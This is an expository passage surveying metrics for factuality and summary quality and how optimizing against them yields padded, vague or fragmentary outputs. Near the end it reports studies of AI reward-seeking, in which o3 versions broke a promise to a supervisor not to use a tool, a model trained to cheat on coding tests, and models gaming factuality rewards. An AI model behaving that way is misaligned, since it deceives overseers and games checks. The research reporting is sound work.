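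Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested whether metrics detect the loss of the most important fact. They collected answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model make two versions of each answer, one without the key information and one with it falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the incomplete version leaves out the sentence that identifies him as Apache, and the false version calls him Sioux.

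They also proposed metrics that consider only vital information. A language model labels each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important, and vital precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. Vital recall uses a separate list of facts from source documents and measures how many of the vital ones the answer contains. These are the averages for questions with a single answer:

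| Metric | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Removing the answer to the question left FActScore almost unchanged but reduced vital recall by nearly half. Vital precision was much better than FActScore at detecting a false answer but, like any measure of precision, could not detect a missing one.

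The same study shows that answers can contain a lot of background even when nobody is trying to inflate a score. Wanner and colleagues observe that the first claim extracted from an answer is often obvious, such as "X is a song". The original answers to single-answer questions contained 22.4 claims on average, and the model labelled 10.4 of them as less important. Nearly half of a typical FActScore on these questions therefore came from claims that hardly helped to answer them.

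Importance is harder to judge when a question has no single answer. In a biography, for example, it is unclear whether someone's birthplace matters more than their occupation. On open-ended questions, removing the key information lowered vital recall only from 40.9% to 29.9% and did not lower vital precision. The tests may also overstate how well the new metrics work, because GPT-4o both selected the information to alter and labeled the vital claims. People might judge importance differently.

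Amatya and colleagues measured a related problem, true claims that have nothing to do with the prompt. They used a language model to identify irrelevant claims and gave no credit for them. For Llama 3.1 8B without extra training in factuality, VERISCORE's precision fell from 35.1% to 28.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 49.1% on other factual prompts. These drops are probably too large, because the model that judged relevance often removed relevant claims. In a hand-checked sample of claims where two of the researchers agreed on the label, it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

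## What happens when systems are built to raise the score

Most of the bad texts with high scores described so far came from people looking for them. Hosking and colleagues chose "The hotel was a building" to show a weakness in SummaC, and Jiang and colleagues tuned models to raise FActScore. But besides comparing finished systems, developers also use metrics to pick the best of several outputs and as the reward in training. Both uses favour whatever the metric overrates, so developers can end up with similar texts without meaning to.

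### Letting a metric choose the output

A summarization system searches for the summary that its own model scores highest for a given source. A reference-free metric also needs only a source and a summary, so a developer can search for the summary that the metric scores highest, as Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. A developer can't do this with ROUGE on a new article, because ROUGE needs a reference summary and nobody has written one yet.

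Nobody can score every possible text, so they tried three shortcuts:

- Direct search. The metric Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. That model can also translate, so they had it produce its own most probable translations.
- Greedy extraction. Starting from an empty summary, they repeatedly added whichever article sentence raised the QuestEval score most. For a three-sentence summary of a 30-sentence article, this means scoring 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 candidates instead of all 4,060 combinations. Malon built his greedy extracts in a similar way.
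- Reranking. An ordinary system wrote several candidates, and the metric picked one. They used this with COMET-QE, a translation metric trained on human ratings.

The outputs scored higher than every existing system on the metric used to select them. For German-to-English translation, the best COMET-QE score among the entries in a 2019 competition was 0.347, while the reranked outputs scored 0.478. Other metrics did not show such gains. The translations that Prism-src generated were only average on BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human one. On REALSumm, the summaries selected using QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE-2.

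Deutsch and colleagues did not collect new human ratings, which would have cost too much. The QuestEval result therefore shows that the extracts shared little wording with the CNN/DailyMail references, which are a poor standard. Some of the translation errors are obvious without ratings, though. One German sentence says that a man is not ill but has a bad hangover, and its word for "hangover" can also mean "cat". Prism-src gave a score of −0.4 to a translation in which he has "only one powerful cat" and a worse score, −1.6, to the correct human translation.

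### Comparing systems that nobody tuned

A metric's biases can also affect how it ranks systems that nobody tuned to it. Deutsch and colleagues took the highest-scoring outputs they had found for each metric, treated them as references, and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to them. These similarities correlated with the metrics' own scores, on average at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. Ranking systems by one of these metrics is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by their similarity to its highest-scoring outputs. For SummaC on hotel reviews, such an output would be something like "The hotel was a building".

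This resemblance doesn't prove that the rankings are wrong. Deutsch and colleagues discuss an earlier study of Prism-src by Agrawal and colleagues, which found no evidence that the resemblance harmed the rankings. Nearly every system in SummEval and REALSumm also beat the references on QuestEval. Deutsch and colleagues regard this as a bias against human writing, but SummEval's experts found many of the systems' summaries more relevant than the references, so QuestEval's scores may have been partly right.

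ROUGE can become less accurate even when models aren't trained to raise it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers chose between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. When the summaries came from models trained to imitate human ones, labelers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When they came from a better model, trained on the labelers' preferences, that figure fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

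### Picking the best of many

Stiennon and colleagues also tested using ROUGE to select summaries. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from one model, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and had people compare it with the human-written summary. They repeated this with reward models, which are trained to predict the labelers' choices. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller number of summaries, and at a much lower level, than with any of the reward models. Selecting by ROUGE did not consistently improve the summaries, and selecting from a large number made them worse.

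Using a different metric for the final evaluation does not fully solve the problem. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show this for machine translation in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They generated 20 translations of each sentence and used a metric to pick one. When COMET picked translations from English to Chinese, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain of that size would normally suggest that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But the chrF score, which is based on shared character sequences, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. A comparison with human ratings of other translations also showed that picking with COMET inflated COMET scores. Picking with BLEURT inflated them too, though less, probably because the two metrics have similar training data and designs.

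The researchers got better results when they used metrics to choose training data. They trained a small model on 80,000 translations that a metric had selected from 10 million. When the metric was COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, the model improved on all nine metrics they tried. The metric scored only existing translations, not the model's own, so training could not reinforce new mistakes that the metric happened to reward. Metrics still tended to give higher scores to models trained on data they had selected.

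Picking the best of N outputs is also limited because it can make any particular output at most N times as likely. Suppose a model writes an empty summary once in a million attempts and the metric always scores it highest. Picking the best of 2,048 outputs would produce an empty summary for only about one article in 500, while training could produce one for every article.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how far a system had moved from the original model by KL divergence. This is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For the best of N, it is

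log N − (N − 1) ÷ N

which gives 2.0 for 20 outputs and 6.6 for 2,048. One of the models they trained against an early reward model reached 250. Light training improved the summaries, but under heavy training the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Yet when picking and training reached the same average reward, people judged the results to be of similar quality. The danger of training seems to be mainly that it can push the score much higher.

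### Training on ROUGE

The clearest result for ROUGE as a training target comes from an older paper, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017). They trained three versions of a model on CNN/DailyMail: one to imitate the references, one by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and one with a mixture of the two. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

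| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the least readable and least relevant summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button begins with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The summary scores 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the imitation model's. The fragments probably raise the score because they contain names and common words that are likely to occur in the reference, and ROUGE does not require complete sentences.

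Training on a mixture of ROUGE and imitation raised ROUGE less than training on ROUGE alone, but its summaries had the best human ratings. Imitation makes fluent sentences more probable, so it discourages fragments. ROUGE was therefore useful in training when combined with imitation, but harmful as the only target.

### Training on entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model on entailment in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. In their main experiment, its summaries were much better than the safe, useless ones one might expect from a reward that favours weak statements. They used XSum, a collection of BBC news articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary. That sentence often contains facts found nowhere else in the article. According to earlier research they cite, the rest of the article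 entails the reference summary in only about 20% of cases, so models that imitate these summaries learn to add unsupported details.

They started with a model trained by imitation and then rewarded it when an NLI model judged that the article entailed its summary. To limit how far it drifted, they subtracted a penalty:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) − α × log(P(new) ÷ P(old))

P(new) is the probability of the summary under the model being trained, and P(old) is its probability under the original model. A summary therefore loses points if training has made it much more likely. On average, the penalty term is α times the KL divergence.

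The table compares the original model with versions trained at α = 0.1 and α = 0.2. The α = 0.2 version also sampled its words less randomly, so the penalty is not the only difference. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries, and the human figures are the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Measure | Original | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the NLI model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
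| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Salient, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Coverage (summary words found in the article) | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 |

With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that raters judged to be supported rose by 29 points, close to the 31-point rise measured with the NLI model. Raters also found more of the summaries salient and concise, although the summaries were 18% shorter. ROUGE-1 fell, but raters had judged only 23.6% of the reference summaries to be supported, so matching the references less closely may have been an improvement.

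The summaries did become vaguer. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from training with the stronger penalty in which the NLI model's classification had changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the summarizer had left out a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader. For example, a summary that said two astronauts had "landed in Florida" later said they had "returned to Earth". The raters weren't asked about specificity, so their answers may not reflect this loss of detail.

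Vaguer summaries were probably better in this case, because many of the lost details had no support in the source. The same reward would improve a model less if it already kept to its source, and could remove more useful detail. XSum's one-sentence summaries also leave little room for padding.

The penalty did not work for every model. The stronger penalty hardly changed the length of summaries from the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, but it shortened those from the smallest, which has 220 million, to half the length of the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a small original model may be worse at giving low probabilities to uninformative summaries, which would make the penalty less effective.

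A system can also be given a second reward instead of a penalty. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), an entailment reward produced higher ROUGE scores when combined with a ROUGE reward than when used alone. That comparison is biased towards the combination, which was rewarded for the same metric used to test it. But people judged summaries from a version with both kinds of reward to be more relevant and readable than those from an earlier system.

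### Rewards for factual claims

Recent work has moved from one-sentence summaries to long answers, which can be padded. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward based on the claim-checking metric VERISCORE. Some of the bad answers in their early experiments were very short, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Others were long but off the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model identified him as an immigration attorney, offered to discuss immigration law instead, and listed many correct facts about it.

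They then compared rewards that combined precision with the number of supported claims, with relevance, or with both. For relevance, a language model judged whether the answer was better than a reference model's. In the final evaluation, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change in quality.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
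| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on number of claims | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding the number of claims as well as precision produced the highest precision in the table but the worst answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had raised both figures by adding general statements that were true but not very relevant. F1@K has the same weakness. Rewarding relevance along with precision lowered precision by only 1.6 points and brought the win rate above 50%.

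The reward for precision alone did not shorten the answers in the table, probably because its formula divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with one claim, if supported, earns 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and an answer with 30 supported claims and no others earns 30 ÷ 31 = 0.97. Adding one to the total removes most of the benefit of saying almost nothing, but it also rewards padding. No human raters checked the answers, so the evidence on quality depends on GPT-4o's judgement.

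Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others in 2026. None clearly improved on the original Llama model in a common test. They confirmed that the reward from Chen's group rises with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, and they describe this as the model gaming its reward. Their counts don't clearly support that description. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, but so did 36% to 46% of the biographies from every model that wrote long answers. Padding would have raised the reward, but this model doesn't seem to have learned to add more of it. They trained it for only a tenth of the published number of steps, so longer training might have had a different effect.

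Two of the other methods changed the form of the answers. FAITH trains on short answers to factual questions, and its model often gave one-word replies even when the prompt called for a long answer. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 17.0%. KnowRL rewards a model more for declining a question than for answering it wrongly, and its published model declined most of the questions in the SimpleQA test. Its score still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 because the metric excluded declined questions.

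Developers now often add further terms to prevent such results. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factual rewards with a general quality reward and a penalty for long or redundant answers. The length penalty in the FActScore software instead lowers the scores of short texts. Either penalty can be sensible, depending on whether the main reward favors long or short texts, but neither measures whether a statement is worth including.

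### Vagueness as a deliberate choice

Some systems are designed to make their claims vaguer. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), a model rewrites its low-confidence claims in more general terms instead of deleting them. This made its answers to two sets of factual questions more accurate but less specific. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes a similar method, which tries to make each claim as precise as the evidence allows.

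This is often the right thing to do, for example if a system can't determine which Metro line a hotel is near. But if it has good evidence for one line, mentioning only the Metro leaves out useful information without lowering precision. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* warns that the method could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone", and recommends reporting both an answer's precision and how much specificity it retains.

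### Models that learn what a grader rewards

All of these failures can occur without the model knowing that a metric exists, because training makes high-scoring texts more probable. But models can also learn that they are being graded and choose their answers accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards.

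Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. The first copy read that the grader rewards one style of computer code while users prefer another, and the second copy read the reverse. They then measured the difference in how often the two copies used the first style. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 points. Both copies read about both styles, so familiarity with a style should not by itself produce a gap.

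The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed fairly flat. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

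| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% depended on what the model believed about the grader, so it is weak evidence of honesty. The size of the trend varied between tasks, and these were unfinished versions of a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The documents may also have had a side effect, since the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set than it had before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

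A flawed reward may make this tendency stronger. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training on a metric that rewards padding might therefore strengthen the tendency as well as teach the model to pad, although cheating on a coding test is a much more blatant exploit than adding a true but irrelevant sentence.

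These experiments covered coding and honesty, but the same method would work for summarization. Researchers could give one copy of a model text stating that graders count supported statements while readers want specific ones, and give another copy text stating the reverse. If the first copy wrote much vaguer summaries of the same hotel reviews, the vagueness would come from what it had learned about the grader, not from a lack of information about the hotel.

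## Current tests of grounded answers, and language models as judges

Developers want their models to rank high on public leaderboards, so a leaderboard that rewards vague answers encourages such answers even if nobody trains on its score. Two well-known leaderboards use language models as judges to measure whether a model keeps to the document in its prompt. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding disqualifies answers that don't address the request, even if the document supports them. Vectara's hallucination leaderboard has no such rule, though it publishes some figures that help readers interpret its scores.

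### How FACTS Grounding judges an answer

Google DeepMind (2024) launched the FACTS Grounding test with 1,719 examples. Each has a document, a request about it and an instruction to answer using only that document. People wrote the requests, which ask for summaries, answers to questions or rewritten documents (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest have 32,000.

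Three language models each judge every answer on two checks. The support check is whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and the request check is whether the answer does enough of what the user asked. An answer that fails the request check counts as inaccurate, however well supported it is.

In one example, the user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report. The answer is that wind energy is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too". In another, the user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the answer is that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. An entailment metric would give both answers high scores, but the request check is meant to reject them.

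The support check also handles padding better than SummaC. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so adding true sentences can't make up for it. But this rule makes long answers more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and an answer with 30 claims passes 55% of the time. Without the request check, a model would have the best chance of passing if it made only one safe claim.

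### What the request check changed

Jacovi and colleagues published scores with and without the request check, averaged over the three judges:

| Model | Support check only | Both checks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |
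| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3 | 74.2 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2 | 71.0 | −1.2 |
| o1-mini | 62.5 | 62.0 | −0.5 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | −0.4 |

Only the top two models changed places in the ranking, and the gap between them was within the margin of error both times.

It would be natural to conclude that few models gave vague answers. The check may simply have missed them, though. It disqualifies an answer only if all three judges find a major problem with it, and the judges were lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 450 answers that people had labelled. The published error rates imply that 150 of these answers were ineligible, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. (This assumes that the "positive" class in the results is the ineligible answers. Otherwise the judges would have rejected most of the good answers, which is hard to square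 with such small changes in the scores.)

Because the judges must all agree to reject an answer, the combined check can't catch more than the 29 of the 150 that GPT-4o caught, or wrongly reject more than the 16 of 300 good answers that GPT-4o rejected. That second limit is about 5%, which is more than the largest drop in the table. The drops could therefore be mostly false alarms, or they could be real failures and the check could be missing many more.

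The judges also run the request check without the document, using only the request, the answer and a baseline answer for comparison. Jacovi and colleagues left the document out because all three judges missed even more of the ineligible answers when it was included. Without it, a judge can detect that an answer about wind energy is vague, but not that a detailed answer left out the report's most important point, unless the baseline answer happens to include that point.

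### The second version, and a stricter test beside it

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe version 2, which has the same prompts and keeps the request check. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three older judges. The researchers compared old and new judges with human labels on 320 answers, and the published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Unsupported answers accepted, of 68 | Supported answers rejected, of 252 |
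|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 1 instructions | 58 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, version 1 instructions | 48 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, version 2 instructions | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5, version 2 instructions | 22 | 69 |

The new judges catch many more unsupported answers but also reject more good ones. Their balanced accuracy is about 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for GPT-5, no better than the 74% SummaC reached on a different benchmark. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2. The top score in version 1 was 83.6, and the stricter judging probably explains part of the fall. Cheng and colleagues give only final scores, so the effect of the request check on these models is unknown.

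Another test in the same suite, FACTS Multimodal, uses questions about images and checks the answers more strictly. For each question, a person lists the essential facts that an answer should contain. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge.

| Model | No contradiction | Covers the essential facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
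| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0% | 58.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% |

GPT-5 mini would rank first of 15 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth if answers only had to avoid contradictions. Requiring answers to cover the expected facts as well puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first and lowers GPT-5 mini's score by almost 24 points. The two tests differ in more than their checks, but a list of expected facts clearly affects the scores more than a general question about whether an answer meets the request.

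### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has asked language models to summarize the same set of documents. Its detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), takes a document and a summary and returns a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

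HHEM descends from the NLI metrics. In *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Vectara describes the first version as a small language model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify summaries as consistent or inconsistent. Vectara calculated its balanced accuracy on the SummaC benchmark as 76.4%, compared with 72.4% for SummaC-Conv.

In the questions and answers with the November 2023 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the maintainers acknowledge that a system that just copied from the source would "absolutely" score 100%, and say they "do not claim to be evaluating summarization quality".

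Not everyone who uses the leaderboard has taken this in. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* page, from a software agency, recommends it as a way to "identify the best performer for your document summarization task". Some rows from the August 2025 edition suggest why that is a bad idea:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
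| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.4% | 99.3% | 96.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 99.6% | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.7% | 100.0% | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% | 98.2% | 107.3 |
| o3 | 6.8% | 100.0% | 77.7 |
| Flan-T5-large | 18.3% | 99.3% | 20.9 |

Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, scores better than both Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. It may well add fewer unsupported details when it summarizes short news articles, but few people would choose it to write their summaries.

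Average summary length helps somewhat in interpreting these figures, because it would reveal a model that wrote one vague sentence per article. But short summaries don't always score well. Flan-T5-large wrote by far the shortest summaries in the table and had the highest hallucination rate. Average length also doesn't show whether a 65-word summary is informative.

The rates also depend heavily on the version of HHEM. In November 2023, GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 3.5% and Claude 2 had 8.5%, about 2.4 times as high. In August 2025, the figures were 1.9% and 17.4%, a ratio of about 9. Each model's answer rate and average length are identical in the two editions, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the same summaries with a newer detector.

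### Refusals and the new dataset

A model that refuses to summarize a document can't hallucinate about it. At first, Vectara dealt with this by scoring only the 831 documents, out of 1,000, that every model had summarized. It also filtered out very short answers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leaderboard treats answers of five words or fewer as refusals. "The hotel was a building" has five words, so it would have counted as a refusal, but "The hotel was a large building" has six and would not have.

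Vectara replaced the dataset around the time Google released Gemini 3 Pro, in late 2025, because the best models had become hard to tell apart. The new dataset has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6% and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. According to DEV.co, the leaderboard now uses HHEM-2.3 and was last updated on 11 May 2026.

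Two of the changes make it a little safer for a model to give unhelpful summaries. Vectara now calculates each model's hallucination rate over only the articles it summarized, and publishes the answer rate so that readers can notice refusals. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10% of the articles but refuses to summarize half of those. Its hallucination rate becomes 5 ÷ 95, or 5.3%, and its answer rate is 95%, just enough to appear in Vectara's chart of the top 25.

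The other change is in the prompt. The old prompt required a summary "covering the core pieces of information described". The new one requires a concise and factual summary, without inference or outside knowledge, that is no longer than 20% of the article. It sets no minimum length and no longer mentions core information, so a model can satisfy it by picking out one safe sentence from a long article.

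### How often model judges are right about support

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested HHEM against other detectors and against general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. They used four collections of summaries with human labels. One of these, FaithBench, is deliberately hard, because its creators chose articles whose summaries had divided existing detectors. These are some of the balanced accuracies for judging a whole summary at once:

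| Judge | Average of four collections | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 58.3% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, prompted | 65.7% | 53.4% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning, prompted | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 77.4% | 62.5% |

Large prompted models did best on average, but only by a small margin, and small prompted models did no better than detectors built for the task. FaithBench chose its articles partly by using HHEM and GPT-4o, which probably lowered their scores on it. HHEM-2.1-Open is the free version, and the commercial HHEM used for the leaderboard may be more accurate.

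Giving the judge annotated examples helped more than changing the judge. In FaithJudge, the judge's prompt also includes other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. With nine such summaries, o3-mini reached 84.0% on FaithBench. Because it needs these annotations, the method works only for articles that people have already annotated, and FaithBench has 75 of them. It also checks only for unsupported content, so it can't penalize a summary for being empty.

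### Agreement with human ratings, compared with ROUGE

People also ask model judges to rate coherence, relevance and other qualities that entailment doesn't cover, and these ratings agree with human ratings much better than ROUGE does. Siledar and colleagues had language models rate summaries from a written description of each quality, using the Amazon summaries on which ROUGE correlated negatively with human ratings. Ratings made with their prompt had an average Spearman correlation of 0.70 with human ratings over seven qualities, including aspect coverage and specificity.

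The gap was similar for news summaries. In *G-Eval* (2023), Liu, Iter and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the SummEval summaries and reported an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the experts' ratings, against 0.19 for ROUGE-1. For relevance alone, the figures were 0.55 and 0.33.

Both collections mix systems of very different quality, so neither 0.70 nor 0.51 is a safe estimate of how well a judge would rank two current models. Judging support also seems harder with newer models. In the study by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time on summaries from systems of SummEval's generation and 62.5% of the time on FaithBench, whose summaries came from newer models. FaithBench's selection of hard cases accounts for some of that drop.

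### Length, style and a judge's own answers

A language model judging which of two answers is better tends to prefer the longer one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) measured this on a leaderboard of chatbot answers. The same GPT-4 model won 22.9% of its comparisons when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for verbose ones. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

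A judge that checks every claim for support has the opposite bias, since each extra claim is another chance for the answer to fail. Combining the two kinds of judgement might cancel some of the bias, but only by luck, because the two effects need not be the same size.

Judges also favour certain styles. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when people preferred the human ones. This could be because GPT-4 favours fluent, orderly prose, or prose like its own.

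On FACTS Grounding, judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, which is why Jacovi and colleagues average over judges from different companies. With two judges, averaging only halves the effect. If GPT-5 overrates its own answers by the same amount, that adds about 1.6 points to its score in version 2, where it leads Gemini 3 Pro by 0.6 points. The panel has no judge from the Claude or Grok families, but the top Gemini model's 12-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is much too large for this bias to explain.

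Fixed, uninformative answers have also scored well with some model judges.

### Putting usefulness into the instructions

A judge that considers usefulness can reject the vague answer about wind energy, which even a better NLI model could not do. How vague an answer the leaderboard accepts then depends on the judges' instructions and on the rule chosen for combining their verdicts. If one judge's objection were enough to disqualify an answer, the FACTS request check would have caught at least 56 of the 150 ineligible answers instead of at most 29, but it would also have rejected at least 49 of the 300 good ones.

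Small changes in the wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Jacovi and colleagues were developing the support check, they tried seven sets of instructions on 402 labelled answers, 62 of them unsupported. With one set, GPT-4o accepted 61 of the 62. Another set made it label every sentence and quote the evidence. With those instructions it accepted 20 of the 62, but it rejected 59 supported answers, compared with 5 under the first set.

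Under those stricter instructions, the judge can still pass empty text. It must pass sentences that need no factual support, such as greetings and opinions, and it may accept outside knowledge that is "truly trivial". "The hotel was a building" could therefore pass even if no review mentioned a building. These allowances are sensible for a support check, but they mean that only the request check can keep an empty answer from getting a perfect score.

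Generic statements are harder to handle than vague ones. "The rooms are clean and comfortable" directly answers a request to summarize a hotel's reviews. The judge is given only the request and the answer, so it can only estimate from its training whether the sentence fits most hotels. Better instructions can't supply that information, but it can come from summaries of other hotels, as in Hosking and colleagues' genericness score, or from a list of the facts that a good answer should include.

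FACTS Multimodal uses such lists, and they changed its ranking. Even with a list, the judge agreed only moderately with people about how many essential facts an answer covered (Spearman correlation 0.64). People also had to write a list for each of about 1,500 questions. This is much the same as writing reference summaries for ROUGE, work that reference-free metrics were supposed to make unnecessary.

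## Deciding whether a metric measures what it claims to

A metric probably needs a list of expected facts if its score is meant to measure how useful a summary is, but it doesn't need one to measure whether the source supports the summary. Social scientists have a similar problem when they measure something they can't observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is. They call this quality a construct, and construct validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects it.

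*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this idea to computer systems. One example is the models that some US school districts use to rate teachers by changes in their students' test scores. A New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Those ratings were unreliable, because a teacher's effectiveness is very unlikely to change that much in a year. SummaC and ROUGE don't have this problem, since the same texts and settings give the same score every time. But as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can be perfectly reproducible and still leave out much of what it is meant to measure.

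Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity and treat each as a matter of degree. Four are especially useful for judging summary metrics.

### Four kinds of validity

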